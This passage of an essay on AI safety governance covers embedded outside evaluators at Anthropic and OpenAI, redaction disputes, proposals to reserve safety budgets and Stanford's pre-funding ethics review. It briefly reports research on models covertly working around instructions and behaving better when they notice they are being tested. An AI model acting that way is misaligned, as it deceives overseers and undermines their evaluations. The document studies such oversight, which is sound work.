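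OpenAI told Axios it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had already delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security. The two dozen sources were anonymous, and too few to show how common these fears are in companies with thousands of employees. But their accounts suggest that in-house researchers are still giving warnings that would be expensive for the companies to follow.

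Anthropic also told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Mills attributes the Hugging Face attack to unreleased models, which supports this claim. A committee that can only stop releases would have had no authority over those models. Companies also use their unreleased models for research, so the people most exposed to a faulty model may be the researchers building the next one.

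### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators, and Altman soon promised the same at OpenAI. On October 15 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving such access to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. The company was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious people or competitors.

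OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and lists four organizations. METR will look for misbehavior in the company's largest training run of its kind to date. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. The terms below come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes Apollo's rules on publication.

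| Evaluator | Access | Limits on what it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in set categories, and decides what belongs in them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information; Apollo can use what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
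| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a few models and selected internal tests | OpenAI may request redactions; Transluce may publish nothing about models used only inside the company |

All three can say publicly when a restriction affected their conclusions. Transluce will also give an unredacted report, including its findings on internal models, to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a release. But Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports similar complaints from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that no evaluator could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak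 to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

METR's recent work at Anthropic shows that access to confidential material can give outsiders a less reassuring picture than public statements do. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR read the confidential version of the same report, in which Anthropic called it plausible that the speedup did exceed two. Most of the METR team then concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as three.

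But readers cannot check METR's conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made the work harder to verify, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. That is a serious reason, because faster rivals would add to the danger METR was measuring, but it would also justify hiding almost anything about how the company trains its models. Redactions were much less of a problem in METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access. With exceptions that the report identifies, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

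Anthropic has compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company, and that Anthropic could take away whatever authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. The point about authority seems the most important, because METR is at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank cannot remove its examiner after a bad report. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and keep them independent.

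### Proposals to reserve a share

The most prominent proposal for AI would set aside a much larger share than the genome program's 5%. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1 to 3% of AI publications concerned safety. A group of Chinese and Western scientists that included Bengio had asked AI developers to commit the same share in October 2023.

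Lilian Coral, writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, wants Congress to fund an international public project modeled on the Human Genome Project. Universities, national laboratories and companies would build openly available models, and the project would include money for ethical, legal and social concerns. This would give some of the researchers an employer with no product to sell. But Coral credits the ELSI program with having "addressed and mitigated" the concerns about genetic sequencing, which is more than its record supports. She also does not explain how the AI scholars' findings would reach anyone with power over private companies.

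Even 5% would be a large sum at an AI company. *The Information* reported that OpenAI told shareholders it had spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025. Five percent of that is $335 million, about 15 times the $23 million the genome program received in all of 2021. If spending continued at the same rate for a full year, 5% would be $670 million, or 29 times as much. One-third of the half-year figure would be $2.2 billion.

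The comparison exaggerates how much more foresight the money would buy, because AI safety experiments often need expensive computing, while ELSI scholars mostly needed money for salaries, travel and interviews. A few million dollars spent interviewing people who rely on chatbots for company might reveal more about psychological harm than the same sum spent on computer chips.

A set-aside also needs a rule about what spending counts. Without one, an AI company could meet a 5% target by relabeling work it already does. Making a chatbot less likely to insult customers, for example, is a safety measure, but it also improves the product, so the company would probably have paid for it anyway. In nanotechnology, the share for "societal" research similarly depended on whether toxicology counted.

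Public figures on AI companies' safety spending are rare and hard to compare. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined several foundations in setting up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research. In 2025 OpenAI's nonprofit foundation announced a $25 billion commitment to medical research and AI safety, but did not at first say how much would go to each. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and protects employees who report such risks, but it sets no minimum for safety spending.

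### What in-house researchers can change

The best argument for paying safety researchers inside AI companies is that they can alter the technology and measure the result. ELSI scholars could not change what the human genome reveals about a person's relatives. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models to consult written rules against secretly working around their instructions. In tests designed to tempt the models, the share of covert actions by one of them, OpenAI's o3, fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained models were also more likely to notice that they were being tested, which explains some of the improvement. The researchers could detect this because they could read the models' written reasoning.

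Technical safety research largely avoids the difficulty the ethicists had at SynBERC, where biologists waited for practical advice that never came. A safety researcher who finds a better training method gives engineers something they can use. This research helps less with harms that depend on how people and institutions behave. For example, experiments on a model won't show whether employers will stop hiring beginners, and a company has less reason to pay for research on that question.

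The researchers' dependence on the company selling the technology is a problem even if they are all honest. NIH quarreled with its ethics working group in 1996, but it wasn't competing to sell genome sequences, and it was legally required to keep funding ethics grants afterwards. An AI company that delays a product may lose customers and investors. Its safety team is most likely to ask for a delay when a model is much stronger than its predecessors, which is also when the company has the most to lose by waiting.

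### Stanford's review before funding

Stanford University has tried attaching conditions to the research money itself. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, describe a board that reviews grant proposals to a large AI institute at the university. Ordinary ethics boards protect the people who take part in a study, and federal rules tell them not to consider the long-range effects of the knowledge it produces. The Stanford board was set up to fill that gap:

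1. Applicants submit a short statement with their proposal, describing the main risks to society and how they have designed the project to reduce them.
2. The institute chooses the proposals it wants to fund on their scientific merits.
3. A panel from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology reads those proposals and may suggest other risks, changes or collaborators.
4. The institute releases the money only after the researchers have completed the process.

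For example, a team building software to keep students from dropping out might realize that the software could concentrate on the students who are easiest to keep and neglect those most at risk. The team could then recruit an expert on inclusive education and test whether the software works equally well for different groups.

The board reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It sent all of the large ones and 29% of the smaller ones back for at least one round of discussion, most often about harm to minority groups, possible misuse, who had a say in the research, and whose data the project would use. In a survey afterwards, 58% of the researchers said the process had influenced their project's design, and all respondents were willing to go through it again.

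The 58% figure is encouraging, because the conference statements that NeurIPS required in 2020 usually came too late to change anything. But the researchers reported it themselves, to a program that their future grants might depend on. Bernstein and colleagues did not compare the projects with similar unreviewed ones, and a change in design does not prove that a project will do less harm.

A company could copy most of Stanford's process by withholding computing power from a project until a panel had reviewed it. But Stanford's institute loses little if a project starts a month late, while the executives who would have to withhold computing power at an AI company also want the model finished. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is better placed to insist on a review because it belongs to the foundation's board, but its best-known power is to stop a model's release, and by then the company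 has already paid to train it.
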